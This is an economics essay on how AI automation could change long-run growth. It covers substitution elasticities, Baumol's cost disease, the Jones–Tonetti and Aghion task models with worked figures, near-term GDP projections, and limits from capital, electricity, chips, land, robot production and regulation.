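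Estimates of σ for broad sectors such as goods and services depend on how the sectors are defined. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi found in 2013 that σ is about 0.85 when they sorted American consumption by what people buy, and close to zero when they sorted it by the industry that adds the value. For example, a restaurant meal is a service when classified as a purchase, and a family can replace it fairly easily with groceries. When the meal is split by value added, the cooking is a service and the potatoes belong to agriculture, and more potatoes can't make up for less cooking.

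| Choice | σ |
|---|---|
| Between tasks (assumed by Jones and Tonetti) | 0.3, earlier 0.5 |
| Capital or labor, average of published estimates | 0.9 |
| Capital or labor, corrected for publication bias only | about 0.5 |
| Capital or labor, corrected for all three problems | 0.3 |
| Capital or labor, plausible range in American studies | 0.45–0.87 |
| Skilled or unskilled workers, United States, corrected | 0.6–0.9 |
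| Goods or services, as people buy them | about 0.85 |
| Goods or services, by the industry that adds the value | near 0 |

Using a σ from the wrong row can change the result greatly. The 19 percent gain in GDP from perfect automation of cognitive work, for example, assumes σ = 0.3. With the 0.85 that describes shoppers' choices, the same formula gives a tenfold increase. A real economy involves both producers' and shoppers' choices. A hospital may be unable to manage without nurses, for instance, even though patients can spend less on hospital care. A model with a single σ has to blend the two.

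### Cost disease in industry data

The shift to services offers a longer record of how slow sectors affect growth. Nordhaus's 2008 study of Baumol's diseases remains the standard test. Besides prices and spending shares, Nordhaus examined who gained from productivity growth, and found that fast-improving industries passed most of their gains on to customers as lower prices. Outside manufacturing, these industries also tended to have slower growth in jobs and hours, which fits Baumol's prediction that labor moves toward the slow sectors.

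These results show that cost disease slowed American growth in the second half of the twentieth century, but not that it must continue to do so. Ngai and Pissarides showed in 2007 that Baumol's mechanism is compatible with steady growth when output is measured in manufactured goods. In their model, workers move toward the consumer sectors with the slowest productivity growth when σ is below one, but manufacturing supplies the machines and other capital goods. Because manufacturing productivity keeps rising, capital keeps accumulating and total output grows at a constant rate by this measure. A service economy in the model therefore doesn't have to stop investing. Growth in real GDP with moving weights still slows, because a rising share of spending goes to things whose output per worker rises slowly.

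Whether the slowdown continues also depends on how spending shifts within services. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2024) divide services into those with fast and slow productivity growth, and conclude that the two groups are substitutes. If so, the slow services don't come to dominate spending, and future losses of growth from cost disease stay limited. Suppose that spending on services starts evenly split between a group that improves by 2 percent a year and a group that never improves. If σ between them is 0.5, the stagnant group has 62 percent of the spending after 50 years, and productivity growth in services as a whole has fallen from 1 percent to about 0.8 percent. If σ is 1.5, the stagnant group has 38 percent, and growth has risen to about 1.2 percent.

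This finding is among the better reasons to doubt that an AI economy's growth must slow to that of its slowest sector. But it rests on past substitution, such as people using a bank's website instead of visiting a branch, so it is weaker evidence about the services that remain once customers have made all the easy switches.

### Rising prices or rising incomes?

Services could also take a growing share of spending because people want more of them as they get richer, even if relative prices stay the same, and this affects estimates of σ. Suppose services become twice as expensive relative to goods, and their share of spending rises from 50 to 60 percent. If price explains the whole change, σ is about 0.4. If higher incomes explain half of the rise in the ratio of services spending to goods spending, σ is about 0.7. In Baumol's two-sector economy with an even start, output could grow to at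 most 3.3 times its initial level with the first value and nearly 11 times with the second.

Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021) built a model that allows for both price and income effects and estimated it with household data from the United States and India and postwar data for 39 countries. They found that σ between broad sectors is below one, but that rising incomes explain most of the movement between sectors within countries. Prices alone therefore can't explain the rise of services, and an estimate that ignores income will usually understate σ.

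An economy with strong income effects can still be held back by its slow sectors. If AI makes people much richer, they may spend a larger share of their income on services whatever happens to prices, and growth will slow if the services they want are hard to improve. This can happen even at σ = 1, where price changes alone would leave spending shares constant.

Household demand may also account for less of the shift to services than either explanation implies. Gan (2026), in *Whose Households?*, traced the income earned in service industries in 76 economies to the final buyers who support it. The service sector can grow without any change in what households buy, as when a manufacturer moves its accounting office into a separate firm. In the median economy, changes in how firms produce and in the industries that investment and exports draw on account for 73 percent of the growth in the service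 share between 1995 and 2018. The share of service income supported by domestic households fell in 61 of the 76 economies. In 2018, services made up about 40 percent of both the Chinese and the Indian economy, but domestic households supported 58 percent of service income in India and only 42 percent in China.

Gan also finds that as income rises, household demand shifts toward services more strongly than the overall service share does. A model that uses the service share to measure what households want will therefore understate the income effect. But his method is an accounting exercise and doesn't separate the effects of income and prices. It also leaves education, health care and public administration out of the service sector, which removes many of the activities Baumol had in mind.

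## The growth rate the economy settles into

Automating a fixed set of tasks raises output only once. If machines took over all cognitive work in a decade, the 19 percent gain at σ = 0.3 would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth during that decade and nothing afterwards. Growth lasts only if machines keep spreading to further tasks, machines keep getting better at the tasks they already do, or people keep getting better at theirs. Task models combine these sources differently, and their long-run growth rates range from almost zero to 19 percent a year. Small changes to the case with the highest rate make growth explosive.

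### Automating a constant fraction of what is left

Aghion and colleagues begin with an economy in which automation is the only form of progress. The workforce is constant, one worker or one machine makes one unit of a task's output, and people invest a fixed share of total output in new machines. The tasks are complements, so σ is below one. Each year firms automate a constant fraction θ of the tasks that people still do. In the long run, output grows at the rate

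g = θ/(1 − σ).

If θ is 1 percent and σ is 0.5, output grows by 2 percent a year, which happens to match the American average since 1870.

The reason is easiest to see at σ = 0.5, where the time needed to produce a unit of output is the sum of the times its tasks take. If the number of human tasks halves, each remaining one has twice as many workers and takes half as long. With half as many tasks, each taking half as long, the time that human tasks add to each unit of output falls to a quarter. Output can therefore quadruple once investment has supplied enough machines for the other tasks. At θ = 1 percent, the human share of tasks halves every 69 years, so output can quadruple every 69 years, which is growth of 2 percent a year.

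| Years from the start | Tasks left to people | Tasks newly automated each year (% of all tasks) | Effective productivity of labor (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 69 | 50% | 0.50 | 4 |
| 139 | 25% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 230 | 10% | 0.10 | 100 |
| 461 | 1% | 0.01 | 10,000 |

Growth can therefore stay steady while the automated share, β, approaches 100 percent. Automation takes over an ever smaller share of all tasks each year, but growth depends on the fraction of remaining human tasks that it takes over, and that fraction stays constant. Cutting the share of human tasks from 2 percent to 1 percent contributes as much to growth as cutting it from 100 percent to 50. An economy that has automated 99 percent of its tasks has as much growth ahead of it as one that has automated none, provided it can keep automating the remainder at the same proportional rate.

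If automation stops, growth in this economy falls to zero, because nothing else improves. There is also a limit to how much faster automation can raise growth, a point Aghion and colleagues credit to the economist Pascual Restrepo. Suppose people invest 20 percent of output and 5 percent of machines wear out each year, the values Jones and Tonetti use. At 2 percent growth, the stock of machines settles at 2.9 times annual output, and capital earns about 35 percent of income. If θ rose to 7.5 percent, growth would reach 15 percent and capital would earn nearly all income. Automating faster than that would not raise growth further, because people wouldn't be saving enough to build machines any faster.

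The value of σ also determines whether a single burst of automation can raise growth permanently. In Zeira's 1998 model, σ equals one, and income per person grows at the rate of general technical progress divided by labor's share of income. With technical progress of 1 percent a year, a burst of automation that raised capital's share from a third to a half would permanently lift growth from 1.5 to 2 percent. Aghion and colleagues reject this version because growth and capital's share were both fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, despite extensive automation. With σ below one, a single burst raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

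### When machines also improve

Aghion and colleagues concede that it is too extreme to assume that machines never get better. Automation raises capital's share of income because machines do more of the work, while better machines lower it because the price of their output falls faster than purchases of it rise. These two effects usually don't cancel, so either capital's share or the growth rate drifts.

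In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, technology of every kind improves by 2 percent a year, and automation proceeds just fast enough to hold capital's share constant. Growth rises at an increasing rate throughout the 150 years that automation continues. In another, 30-year spells of automation alternate with 30-year pauses, while technology improves by 0.4 percent a year. This produces periods of slow growth and a high capital share, which they find at least superficially similar to the recent American experience.

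They also noted that growth would be steady if better machines lowered capital's share exactly as fast as automation raised it, but this looked like an unlikely coincidence. B. Jones and Liu took up the idea in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2024). (Benjamin Jones is one of the two Joneses who wrote the 2019 chapter with Aghion.) According to Jones and Tonetti, the paper shows that the two forces can produce a balanced growth path even when automation is far from complete, and then builds a model in which automation itself results from innovation. Stable growth and a stable labor share are therefore compatible with rapid technical change in machines.

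The forces cancel more easily if machines are worst at the tasks they take over last. A newly automated task then absorbs a lot of capital, which can offset rapid improvement in the tasks automated earlier. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations that works this way, machines start out improving by about 4 percent a year, yet capital's share stays close to 36 percent.

B. Jones and Liu also estimated machines' productivity at their tasks in American manufacturing, and found that it has grown little since 1960. This seems to contradict Jones and Tonetti's finding that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but the two estimates use different assumptions. B. Jones and Liu hold people's productivity constant and attribute all productivity growth to automation and better machines, while Jones and Tonetti take the pace of automation from ChatGPT's lists of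 tasks. Part of the gap may also come from averaging, since machines are still mediocre at newly automated tasks, which lowers the average even if every machine is improving. If the slower figure were right, past growth would have come mainly from automating more tasks, and a slowdown in automation would reduce growth by more than better machines could make up.

### Three endings

Jones and Tonetti rank tasks from easiest to hardest for machines. The long-run outcome depends on how productive machines are relative to people at the hardest tasks.

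If machines can never do some of these tasks, output comes to depend entirely on those tasks as machines become extremely productive at everything else, and income per person grows only as fast as people get better at them. Jones and Tonetti's examples include calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sports. They set people's initial rate of improvement at 0.5 percent a year, a number they chose "via introspection" to fit the low rates they had inferred from past data. They suggest only that people will probably do this work for at least several decades, but the model requires people to do it forever.

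If machines have some ability at every task, however poor, firms will automate every task in finite time, because rising wages eventually make even a clumsy machine cheaper than a worker. Once machines can produce everything, including more machines, labor no longer limits output. Each improvement in machines then raises how much a given stock of them can produce and reinvest, so the growth rate keeps rising and growth becomes explosive.

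In the intermediate case, machines' relative ability falls toward zero as tasks get harder, but reaches zero only at the hardest task. People always have some work, but their share of tasks shrinks toward zero. Growth can either settle at a finite rate or explode, depending on how strongly it leads to further growth. Jones and Tonetti use this case as their baseline.

### How strongly growth feeds on itself

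In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the economy spends a fixed share of output on research. Research produces ideas, which make people a little better and machines much better at their tasks. Firms then automate more, which raises output and, with it, the research budget. The strength of this loop, Φ, is the percentage by which income per person eventually rises when research spending rises by 1 percent.

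If the population grows at rate n and income per person at rate g, output and research spending both grow at g + n. Income per person must then grow at Φ(g + n), which gives

g = Φn/(1 − Φ).

Population growth of 1 percent raises research by 1 percent, which raises income by Φ percent. That extra income pays for more research, which raises income by another Φ² percent, and so on. If Φ is below one, each round is smaller than the last, and the rounds add up to a finite growth rate. If Φ is above one, each round is larger, and growth explodes even with a constant population.

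For the calibration based on American private business, Jones and Tonetti obtain a Φ of 0.95. Because new ideas get harder to find, 1 percent more research eventually adds only a third of a percent to the stock of ideas. One percent more ideas makes people 0.5 percent more productive and machines 4.13 percent more productive. The formula for Φ multiplies the machine gain by the ratio of capital's share of income to labor's, which settles at about 0.57. Φ is therefore (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13)/3, or 0.95. With population growth of 1 percent, income per person eventually grows by 19 percent a year.

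That rate is very sensitive to the inputs because 1 − Φ is in the denominator and is so small. The table shows what the same equations imply when one input changes.

| Case | Φ | Long-run growth of income per person |
|---|---|---|
| Private business, population growing 1% a year | 0.95 | 19% |
| Population growing 0.5% a year | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| Constant population | 0.95 | 0% |
| Capital's share settling at 35% instead of 36% | 0.91 | 10% |
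| Capital's share settling at 38% | 1.01 | explosive |
| Some tasks never automated (capital's share falls to zero) | 0.17 | 0.2% |
| Machines everywhere improving as in the computer industry | 2.06 | explosive |

Capital's actual share of private-business income was 42 percent in 2023, already above the level at which growth would explode if the share stayed there. Population growth matters just as much. The 19 percent depends on the population growing by 1 percent a year forever, however well machines perform. If the population were constant, growth in the baseline would eventually fade.

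If people must always do some tasks, growth eventually settles at about 0.2 percent a year by the equations, which is even lower than the 0.5 percent at which people initially improve. The rate falls because people's improvement depends on new ideas, and research slows along with the rest of the economy.

Jones and Tonetti also give an approximate formula that links Φ to past data:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ))/output growth.

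With the measured automation rate of 1.7 percent, σ = 0.3 and output growth of 3 percent, Φ is just under one. An automation rate of 1.8 percent would push it above one. Halving the measured rate alone would lower Φ to about 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3 percent a year. ChatGPT's list of tasks isn't precise enough to separate a rate of 1.7 percent from one of 1.8 percent, so we can't tell from the evidence whether baseline growth is ultimately bounded.

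The choice of σ has the same effect. In Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 slides, σ was 0.5 and Φ was 1.40, so growth exploded even though people always had some work. The explosion was slow, with income becoming infinite after 178 years according to a simple approximation in the slides. Two months later, with σ at 0.3, the same case led to bounded growth.

### The two simulations

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures, starting around 2020. In one, automation continues as it has in private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. They regard the two as extremes and expect the actual path to mix them.

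If past patterns continue, growth accelerates very gradually. The simulation has had at least three sets of numbers in 2026. Jones was still presenting the January numbers in February, the March draft replaced them, and Jones's May 1 slides give the most recent ones.

| Version (2026) | σ | Growth in 2020 | 2040 | 2060 | 2080 | Income per person in 2060 (no acceleration = 1) | Long-run growth in the baseline |
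|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 0.5 | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 3.1% | 1.19 | explosive |
| March | 0.3 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 1.13 | 19% |
| May | apparently 0.2 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 1.15 | not reported |

(The introduction to the March draft says that growth reaches 2.5 percent by 2075, later than its chart shows.)

The May version's σ comes from a July post by Bayesian Investor, which discusses a copy of the paper that sets σ to 0.2 and has growth figures matching the May slides. A lower σ should by itself weaken the feedback, and the approximate formula would give a Φ of about 0.88 and long-run growth of 7 percent. But growth in the May version is slightly faster than in March, so Jones and Tonetti must have changed other inputs too. The 19 percent therefore applies to the March version, and the current long-run rate could be quite different.

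The forecasts for this century have changed much less than the long-run rates. In all three versions, automation adds 3 or 4 percent to income per person by 2040 and between 13 and 19 percent by 2060. The March version has a long-run growth rate of 19 percent, but its growth is still below 3 percent in 2080. By then, income per person is about four and a half times its 2020 level, and most of that increase would have happened with steady growth of 2 percent a year.

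The growth rate approaches 19 percent so slowly because Φ is close to one. Each round of feedback is only 5 percent smaller than the one before, so the growth rate is the sum of many small rounds. It takes 14 rounds to reach half of the total, and a round is not complete until new research has led to better machines and firms have put them to use.

The three endings also look alike for about 75 years. Firms keep automating at a rising rate in all of them, and the permanent human tasks don't hold the economy back until machines have taken over nearly everything else. In the simulation with permanent weak links, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, down from 19 percent in 2023. At the historical automation rate of 1.7 percent a year, that decline would take almost 110 years. Because automation speeds up, the simulated economy reaches 3 percent sooner, but not before the end of the century.

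Even several more decades of ordinary growth data would help little in predicting whether growth will eventually explode, settle at a high rate or fade. Nor would a modest acceleration help much, since all three paths begin with one. Evidence about whether machines are improving at the hardest tasks would be more informative. Any improvement, even from a very low level, would make an outcome with permanent weak links less likely.

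Growth accelerates much faster in the computer-industry simulation. In the March version, growth is 4.2 percent a year at the start, 6.1 percent in 2030 and 9.6 percent in 2040. By 2050, income per person is 7.4 times what it would have been without the acceleration. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks, in which case growth eventually falls back to a low rate. Weak links still delay the explosion by decades, even though Φ is 2.06.

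Growth is even faster in the May version, starting at 4.7 percent and reaching 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13.0 percent in 2040. Income per person in 2050 is 23.5 times the no-acceleration level, more than three times the March figure. The revisions change this simulation much more than the private-business one, which they barely affect, because the feedback here is so strong.

Both versions start with growth more than twice the long-run American average of about 2 percent a year, because they assume that machines throughout the economy already improve as fast as they have in computing. In private business as a whole, machines have improved much more slowly. If they began to match the computer industry now, the simulated dates would have to be pushed back by several years. A large break from past patterns could still come later, and some people expect one soon. Bayesian Investor, for example,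 predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

### Projections for the next decade

Most projections by economists and institutions cover a much shorter period. They measure how far AI raises output on the way to a new level, so they reveal little about the rate at which growth finally settles. Jones and Tonetti cite two estimates of how much AI will add to productivity growth over a decade. Acemoglu (2024) estimates less than 0.1 percentage points a year, while Aghion and Bunel (2024), who question some of Acemoglu's choices of data, estimate 0.7 points. Over ten years, the total gain is less than 1 percent on Acemoglu's estimate and about 7 percent on Aghion and Bunel's. Jones and Tonetti's private-business simulation produces a gain between the two, 3 or 4 percent by 2040, but over 20 years.

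Other models describe much faster change. The AI company Anthropic has published economic scenarios that track cognitive workers separately. In one, GDP growth rises to 15 percent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In a milder scenario, GDP rises by 8 percent by 2030 and cognitive employment falls by 4 percent. Anthropic also surveyed American adults, and the median answers were consistent with the milder scenario, but people's expectations are weak evidence about how quickly the economy can change.

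The policy research organization RAND ran a growth model many times with different assumptions to compare a "Tool World," in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World," in which it can replace them completely. Annual GDP growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher in the Agent World, but the median difference was only 2.6 points, so a minority of runs with very fast growth pulled up the average. RAND treats the result as an upper bound because it assumes that developers solve the safety problems of advanced AI and companies deploy it successfully.

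Cost disease affects such projections more when AI improves a sector faster. Suppose AI raises productivity growth by 3 percentage points a year in industries that account for 30 percent of spending, and σ is 0.5. At first this adds 0.9 points to total growth. The industries' share of spending falls as their prices fall, but the AI improvement still adds 0.8 points after ten years, so ignoring the shift between sectors would make little difference. If AI instead raised productivity growth in the same industries by 20 points a year, it would add 6 points to total growth at first but only 2.7 points after ten years, because those industries would then account for less than 14 percent of spending.

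## Physical capital, energy and land as limits

A machine that can do a job perfectly still needs a factory to build it, electricity to run it and land to stand on. People can accumulate machines and buildings without any obvious limit, but this takes saving and time. Producers can expand the supply of electricity and chips, though each addition may cost more than the last. The supply of land hardly changes, even when its price rises. Shortages of machines and power mostly slow the move to an automated economy. Fixed land matters less at first, but it can eventually cap the level of output.

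### Saving and building

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output a year and owns 286 units of capital (machines and buildings), the amount implied by 20 percent saving, 5 percent depreciation and 2 percent growth. Of the 20 units it saves each year, about 14 replace capital that has worn out, and the other six enlarge the stock by 2 percent. Now suppose AI makes it worthwhile to own twice as much capital. At the old saving rate, doubling the stock would take 35 years, even if output grew in step with it. If people saved 40 percent, it would take between 8 and 16 years, depending on how much the new capital raised output along the way. A single country could speed this up by borrowing abroad, but the world as a whole could not.

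Building quickly also costs more than building slowly, because firms bid against each other for electricians and machine tools and install equipment before anyone knows how to use it well. Economists call the extra expense adjustment costs. If each percentage point of capital growth above 2 percent a year made new capital 5 percent more expensive, the capital stock of the economy that saves 40 percent would grow by about 6.5 percent a year instead of 9, and would take at least 11 years to double instead of 8. Adjustment costs fade once growth returns to an ordinary rate, so they don't limit how much capital the economy eventually accumulates. But an economy that tried to grow by 20 percent a year forever would keep paying them, which would lower its long-run growth.

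While people still do some essential tasks, saving can't sustain growth by itself, because each extra machine adds less than the one before.

### Electricity and chips

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world's data centers to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year by 2030, double the current level, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) attributes this November projection to the agency's Stated Policies Scenario. An earlier projection, in the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, showed their use rising from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030.

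Growth in data centers' electricity use from 485 to 1,000 TWh in five years is about 16 percent a year. That is fast for the power industry, but the increase is small compared with world supply. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA expects world electricity use to rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 in 2030, so data centers' share would rise from just under 2 percent to about 3 percent. Renewable output alone should grow by about 1,000 TWh a year, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, so about six months of that growth would cover data centers' five-year increase.

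Getting the power to the right places is harder. Kitson reports that the IEA's November outlook warned of strained grids and disrupted equipment supply chains. Of two earlier IEA publications, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* lists shortages of gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips, along with delays in grid connections and other approvals. *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) adds transmission lines, computer memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins chips and memory into one unit, and plots these bottlenecks on a scale of two to six years. In *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, Morales (2026) regards power grids as a tighter bottleneck than chips and counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Running nonstop, those sites would use nearly 440 TWh a year, most of the projected increase.

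A queue for transformers means that demand exceeds what existing factories can make. It is weak evidence of how many transformers the world could make in 15 years, because shortages also raise prices, which gives manufacturers a reason to expand. The IEA describes the bottlenecks as near-term and sees more room for growth later. If costs kept rising after producers had had a decade to respond, that would be much stronger evidence of a lasting limit. Permits are a partial exception, since paying more doesn't always secure one.

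Chip supply has grown quickly despite the shortages. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. Capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold. The record power capacity for a single data center has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

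These trends are hard to reconcile with the electricity projections. Growing 2.5-fold a year, AI computing would increase almost a hundredfold in five years, while the IEA expects AI-focused data centers to use only three times as much power in 2030. Unless computing per unit of electricity doubles every year, either the growth of computing will slow or AI will need more power than the IEA projects.

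### Physical work that takes too much computing

Limited computing could also leave some physical work to people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) starts from a model by Pascual Restrepo in which AI can do any human task given enough computing, and labor's share of income tends to zero. In Bara's version, replacing an hour of human work takes c units of computing, where c is far larger for physical tasks than for cognitive ones, and infinite for some physical tasks.

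In Bara's finite-compute case, the world's computing capacity levels off at some maximum, Q. People keep part of an essential physical task if

c × L > Q,

where L is the amount of human labor that goes into the task in the long run. Suppose a task takes a billion hours of work a year, and a machine needs 10²¹ operations to replace each hour. Full automation would then take 10³⁰ operations a year, and people would keep some of the work if capacity never got that high.

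The arithmetic is sensible, but the formal proof adds little to it. Bara assumes that people do a positive amount of the task in the long run, which is nearly the conclusion. The proof also relies on output growing without limit, which is impossible in this model if the workforce, the computing supply and the cost of automation are all fixed. The finite-compute case therefore describes an economy that has stopped growing, so it is a poor guide to one that keeps growing while people do the physical work.

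In the unbounded-compute case, the economy eventually has enough compute for any task that requires a finite amount, so people keep a physical task permanently only if its compute requirement, c, is infinite. In Bara's example, cognitive work takes 10¹⁴ operations an hour, physical work takes 10²¹, and computing grows by about 22 percent a year. Machines can take over all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. Labor's share of income falls from 100 percent to 50 percent in between, and then to zero.

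The 80-year gap is very sensitive to the assumed growth rate and starting level of computing. If computing grew 2.5-fold a year, machines could take over the physical work after 20 years instead of 92. The example also starts with 10²² operations a year, whereas Bara's introduction gives that number as the world's capacity per second. If the example used the per-second figure, machines could take over the physical work after about six years even at the slower growth rate, although the example has only 500,000 workers to replace.

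An infinite c guarantees that people keep working, but it doesn't determine how fast the economy grows or how much workers earn. Bara assumes that σ between cognitive and physical work is one and weights them equally. If computing grows by 20 percent a year while the workforce and its productivity stay constant, output then grows by 10 percent a year forever and labor's share of income stays at one half, even though machines never do the physical tasks. With σ = 0.5 and the same even split of income at the start, output could at most double, and labor's share would approach 100 percent. So the slow growth in models with permanent human tasks comes from combining those tasks with a low σ.

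Physical limits alone also seem unlikely to make c infinite, since a human body does this work on roughly 100 watts. An infinite c is more plausible where customers or the law require a person, but then no amount of computing or improvement in robots would help.

### Robots that build robots

The case against a lasting physical limit is that robots would turn physical labor into another kind of capital. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that an AI able to do every remote job would already have the skills to control machinery. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so the missing part has long been control rather than the hardware. Robots would also be cheap. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of labor costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

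Factories are of little use without workers to staff them, so Americans today consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out capital. An economy that could build its own workers could reinvest far more. To estimate how fast it could grow, Binder used American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and calculated the highest rate at which all of them could expand together. At that rate, output would double about once a year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. The estimate requires no new technology, and a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips barely changes it. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years.

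*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note, reaches a similar figure for self-replicating robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) covers an earlier stage, in which human workers and engineers still run the factories.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots made per year (trend, 2022–2025) | 6 months | Denain and Rivière |
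| Four-legged robots made per year (same trend) | 10 months | Denain and Rivière |
| Robotic arms made per year (same trend) | about 8 years | Denain and Rivière |
| Mature types of robot made per year, after a surge in demand | 10–16 months | Denain and Rivière |
| Number of robots in the world, latest doubling | 6 years | Davidson and Hadshar |
| Self-replicating robots | about 1 year | Davidson and Hadshar |
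| Output of a fully automated economy | about 1 year | Binder |
| The same, reinvesting half its output | 20 months | Binder |

The six-month figure for humanoids means little, because manufacturers made only about 16,000 in 2025, mostly for research and marketing. New factories take 6 to 12 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, and current output of these would support at most 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Billions of people do physical work, so even ten million robots a year would replace only a small part of it at first. Binder also expects a slow start, with total production taking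 several years to double and electricity generation taking about four.

A simple formula gives a rough check on the one-year doubling time. If machines do all the work, then

growth rate = reinvested share of output ÷ capital-output ratio − depreciation rate.

With the ratio of 2.9 and depreciation of 5 percent, reinvesting all output would give growth of 30 percent a year and a doubling time of 2.3 years. Doubling every year would require a ratio of about 1.3. A ratio that low is plausible for an economy that makes mostly machines, materials and energy, but less so for one that also builds many homes, hospitals and offices. Machine owners would also have to keep reinvesting most of the output. Binder expects competition between companies and between countries to push them to do so.

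Binder argues that a few tasks left to people wouldn't matter much. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from all the other tasks could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. By then, Binder thinks, someone would probably have automated the remaining tasks. At one doubling a year, though, 20-fold growth takes little more than four years, so the argument depends on solving the hardest problems in automation in that time.

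Mining is only about 1 percent of output today, so resource costs would have to rise a great deal to slow this economy much. If the economy used materials in fixed proportion, a tenfold rise in their cost would make everything about 9 percent more expensive, and a hundredfold rise would roughly double all prices.

Despite Binder's title, yearly doubling with fixed technology is not explosive growth. Growth would be explosive only if better technology kept shortening the doubling time. Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot population's growth rate to double after the number of robots has doubled one to five times. Binder also measures physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP. Steel and robot production could double every year, but if households spent most of their income on things that robots couldn't multiply, measured GDP would grow much more slowly.

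### Land and sites

Well-placed land is one such limit. Suppose a house costs $400,000, half for the building and half for the site. If robots cut the cost of the building by 80 percent, the house costs $240,000, and the site is now 83 percent of the price. As people get richer, they also bid more for good sites, so the price of the house could rise again even if the building became free.

The same can happen to the whole economy. Suppose land starts with 5 percent of income and its supply is fixed, while all other inputs grow. The table shows the results for two values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between land and the other inputs.

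| Other inputs (start = 1) | Output, σ = 0.5 | Land's share of income | Rent per acre (start = 1) | Output, σ = 1 | Land's share of income | Rent per acre (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 34% | 48 | 8.9 | 5% | 8.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 84% | 282 | 79 | 5% | 79 |
| unlimited | 20 | 100% | 400 | unlimited | 5% | unlimited |

At σ = 0.5, landowners eventually receive almost all income, and output can never exceed 20 times its starting level. At σ = 1, land slows growth by a twentieth. Any such ceiling is far above today's output, so output could grow rapidly for decades even with fixed land.

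Higher rents also lead people to use less land, for example by building upward or moving factories to deserts, which raises σ over long periods. Better technology can have the same effect. Although farms use far more land than cities do, agriculture's share of American GDP shrank, largely because yields rose faster than the demand for food. Land is more likely to become a weak link in housing than in manufacturing, because people want homes near particular schools, beaches or city centers, while a robot factory or a solar farm can go almost anywhere with a power line and a road.

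Land prices could rise long before rents do. The price of a plot is roughly its yearly rent divided by the difference between the interest rate and the expected growth rate of rent. If interest is 5 percent, a plot that rents for $10,000 a year is worth $250,000 when buyers expect rents to grow by 1 percent a year, but $500,000 when they expect 3 percent. Rapid automation would probably also raise interest rates, because investment in robots would earn high returns, which would hold land prices down.

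If growth continued for long enough, space would limit even industries that can locate anywhere. The world used an average of about 3.2 terawatts of electricity in 2025, and the Earth intercepts around 170,000 terawatts of sunlight. An economy that doubled its electricity use every year from that level would need all of that sunlight after about 16 years. Nuclear power could replace some of it, but the waste heat would become a problem at that scale. Long before then, growth would depend on how quickly people learned to get more from each acre and each unit of energy, however fast robots could copy themselves.

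## Regulation and publicly funded services

Regulation can keep a sector's productivity growth slow even when machines could do its work cheaply and power and land are plentiful. If the law requires a person to do an essential task, that task can't be automated while the law is in force. Governments pay for much of health care and education, so slow productivity growth there puts pressure on public budgets.

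### How a rule creates a slow sector

The effect of a rule depends on how much human work it requires, and a staffing ratio requires a lot. If a hospital must employ one nurse for every five patients, nursing hours per patient can't fall no matter how good the machines get. The hospital's nursing cost per patient then rises as fast as nurses' wages, as labor costs do in Baumol's example of the horn players.

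If regulation requires a human to sign off on each case, AI can still raise productivity, but only up to a limit. Suppose a doctor spends 20 minutes reading records and five minutes making the decision on each case. If AI takes over the reading, the doctor can handle five times as many cases, but further improvements in AI won't increase that number unless the doctor also decides faster. Licensing restricts who may do the work but not how many clients each license holder serves, so it slows a sector mainly when license holders are scarce or must do the work personally.

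Liability makes automation more expensive without forbidding it. Suppose a machine handles a case for $5 and a person charges $40, but the machine's mistakes cost the firm an average of $50 a case in damages. The firm would keep the person even if the machine were free to run, but would switch if the machine became reliable enough. Liability is therefore less likely than a staffing ratio to block automation permanently.

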